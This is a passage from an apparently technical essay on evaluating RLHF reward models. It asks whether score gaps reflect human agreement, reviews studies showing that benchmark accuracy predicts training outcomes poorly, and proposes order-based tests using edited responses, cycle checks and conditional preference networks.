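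This fits the distinction between an optimiser that uses only ranks and one that uses gaps, but doesn't prove that gaps are responsible. A poorly matched reward model may also misorder the responses that the policy produces. *R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models (language models that write out a judgement) whose accuracies were within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks. A policy trained with one kept improving, while a policy trained with the other got worse.

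Other studies find that benchmark scores don't reliably predict results after training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), higher RewardBench scores among top models correlated with worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, higher than those for the older benchmarks it tested. All its coefficients are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that it compared six reward models. With so few, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be chance.

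### Do larger gaps mean more agreement?

A large gap between two responses' rewards might mean that the reward model is more likely to be right, that more people agree or that people care more. The evidence is strongest for the first. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on records of real conversations and tested them on pairs with a known better response. The gap was a reliable guide to how likely the model's choice was to be right, so discarding pairs with small gaps filtered out uncertain predictions. The test didn't measure how many people would agree with the choice or how much they would care.

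*CHARM* (2025) comes closer to measuring agreement. It uses reward scores to calculate how often one language model should beat another, and compares this with the win rate implied by their Chatbot Arena ratings. The two didn't match before calibration, because the reward model overvalued some language models' responses. Calibration against human votes reduced the mismatch, including for language models not used in the calibration. But these win rates are averages over many prompts, so they can't show whether the score gap between a particular pair of responses is right.

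*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares people's ratings of response pairs with ratings derived from models. For one large reward model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the rank correlation was 0.25 on all 500 pairs and 0.11 on the 325 with the most disagreement. Some decline is likely for any model, because average ratings tend to bunch together when people disagree. But the correlation is weak even on all 500 pairs, which is consistent with the earlier findings that reward models give disputed and undisputed pairs similar score gaps, and that these gaps predict annotators' grades little better than guessing.

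The relation between score and rank also changes from prompt to prompt. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and plotted each score against its rank. The curves differed, so the same score could mean an excellent response to one prompt and an ordinary one to another. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) warns that researchers can overlook such calibration problems when they report only benchmark accuracy.

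### Inspecting the order

A developer who distrusts the gaps between scores can still learn a lot about a reward model by editing responses and recording which edits reverse their order. Existing benchmarks do part of this. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), RM-Bench tests whether reward models detect subtle changes in content and whether their rankings hold up when style differs. Malik and colleagues describe reWordBench, which introduces typing errors and paraphrases.

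Suppose we write a correct and an incorrect answer to a question, each with and without attractive formatting. The correct answer should score higher when both have the same formatting. If the formatted incorrect answer scores higher than the plain correct one, formatting outweighs correctness for this reward model on this question. Adding the formatting in stages would show how much of it is needed to reverse the order. These comparisons can reveal a trade-off between the two qualities without measuring either one, and no order-preserving transformation of the scores could change the results.

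Another test is to reword the prompt and check whether the responses stay in the same order. We can't compare their scores across the two versions.

Checking for cycles is useful only for systems that can produce them. A model that gives each response a fixed score can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. Cycles can occur when a language model judges pairs directly, or when several reward models decide by majority vote. For example, if three reward models rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, each response loses to another by two votes to one. Averaging the models' scores would hide this conflict.

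To state what the order should be, developers could borrow *conditional preference networks* from artificial intelligence research. A network lists the features of an option and draws an arrow from one feature to another if the preferred value of the second depends on the first. Each preference holds only when everything else is equal. A network for answers to mathematics questions might contain two rules:

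- A correct answer is better than an incorrect one.
- A long answer is better than a short one if it shows its working, and worse if it doesn't.

Here an arrow runs from "shows working" to "length". Three yes-or-no features give eight kinds of answer, and the rules cover eight comparisons in which only correctness or only length changes. We can check the reward model's order in each. The rules don't determine the order of every pair, such as a long correct answer and a short incorrect one when neither shows working. A reward model must still score both, so inspecting it can reveal a ranking that nobody chose deliberately.

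The method needs many more comparisons as features are added. Ten yes-or-no features give 5,120 comparisons that change one feature at a time. It is also rarely possible to change only one feature of a text, since making an answer longer usually changes its content.

Reading only the order prevents us from treating an arbitrary gap as a measure of what people care about, but it ignores spacing that affects training. Scores of 100, 1 and 0 for responses A, B and C give the same order as scores of 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, though, KL-regularised training multiplies the odds of A over B by about 10⁴³ under the first set and by about 2.7 under the second. Smaller differences in spacing also affect training, including its speed, as the results on reward variance showed.

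Kaufmann and colleagues provide a possible example from a simulated driving task. They trained one reward model with Bradley–Terry and another with ResponseRank, which also used the strength of each preference. The two models ordered almost the same share of pairs correctly, 84.5% and 84.3%, but the policies trained on them finished with average rewards of 11.6 and 12.1. The ResponseRank policy also finished with a higher reward when they added noise. In a simulated walking task without noise, however, it finished with a lower reward even though its reward model was slightly more accurate, and the results varied widely between runs.

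Anyone who inspects the order therefore also needs to check for extreme reward gaps among the responses that the policy is likely to produce. This check doesn't require any view about how strongly people prefer A. A gap of 99 points will affect training even if it is meaningless as a measurement of preference.
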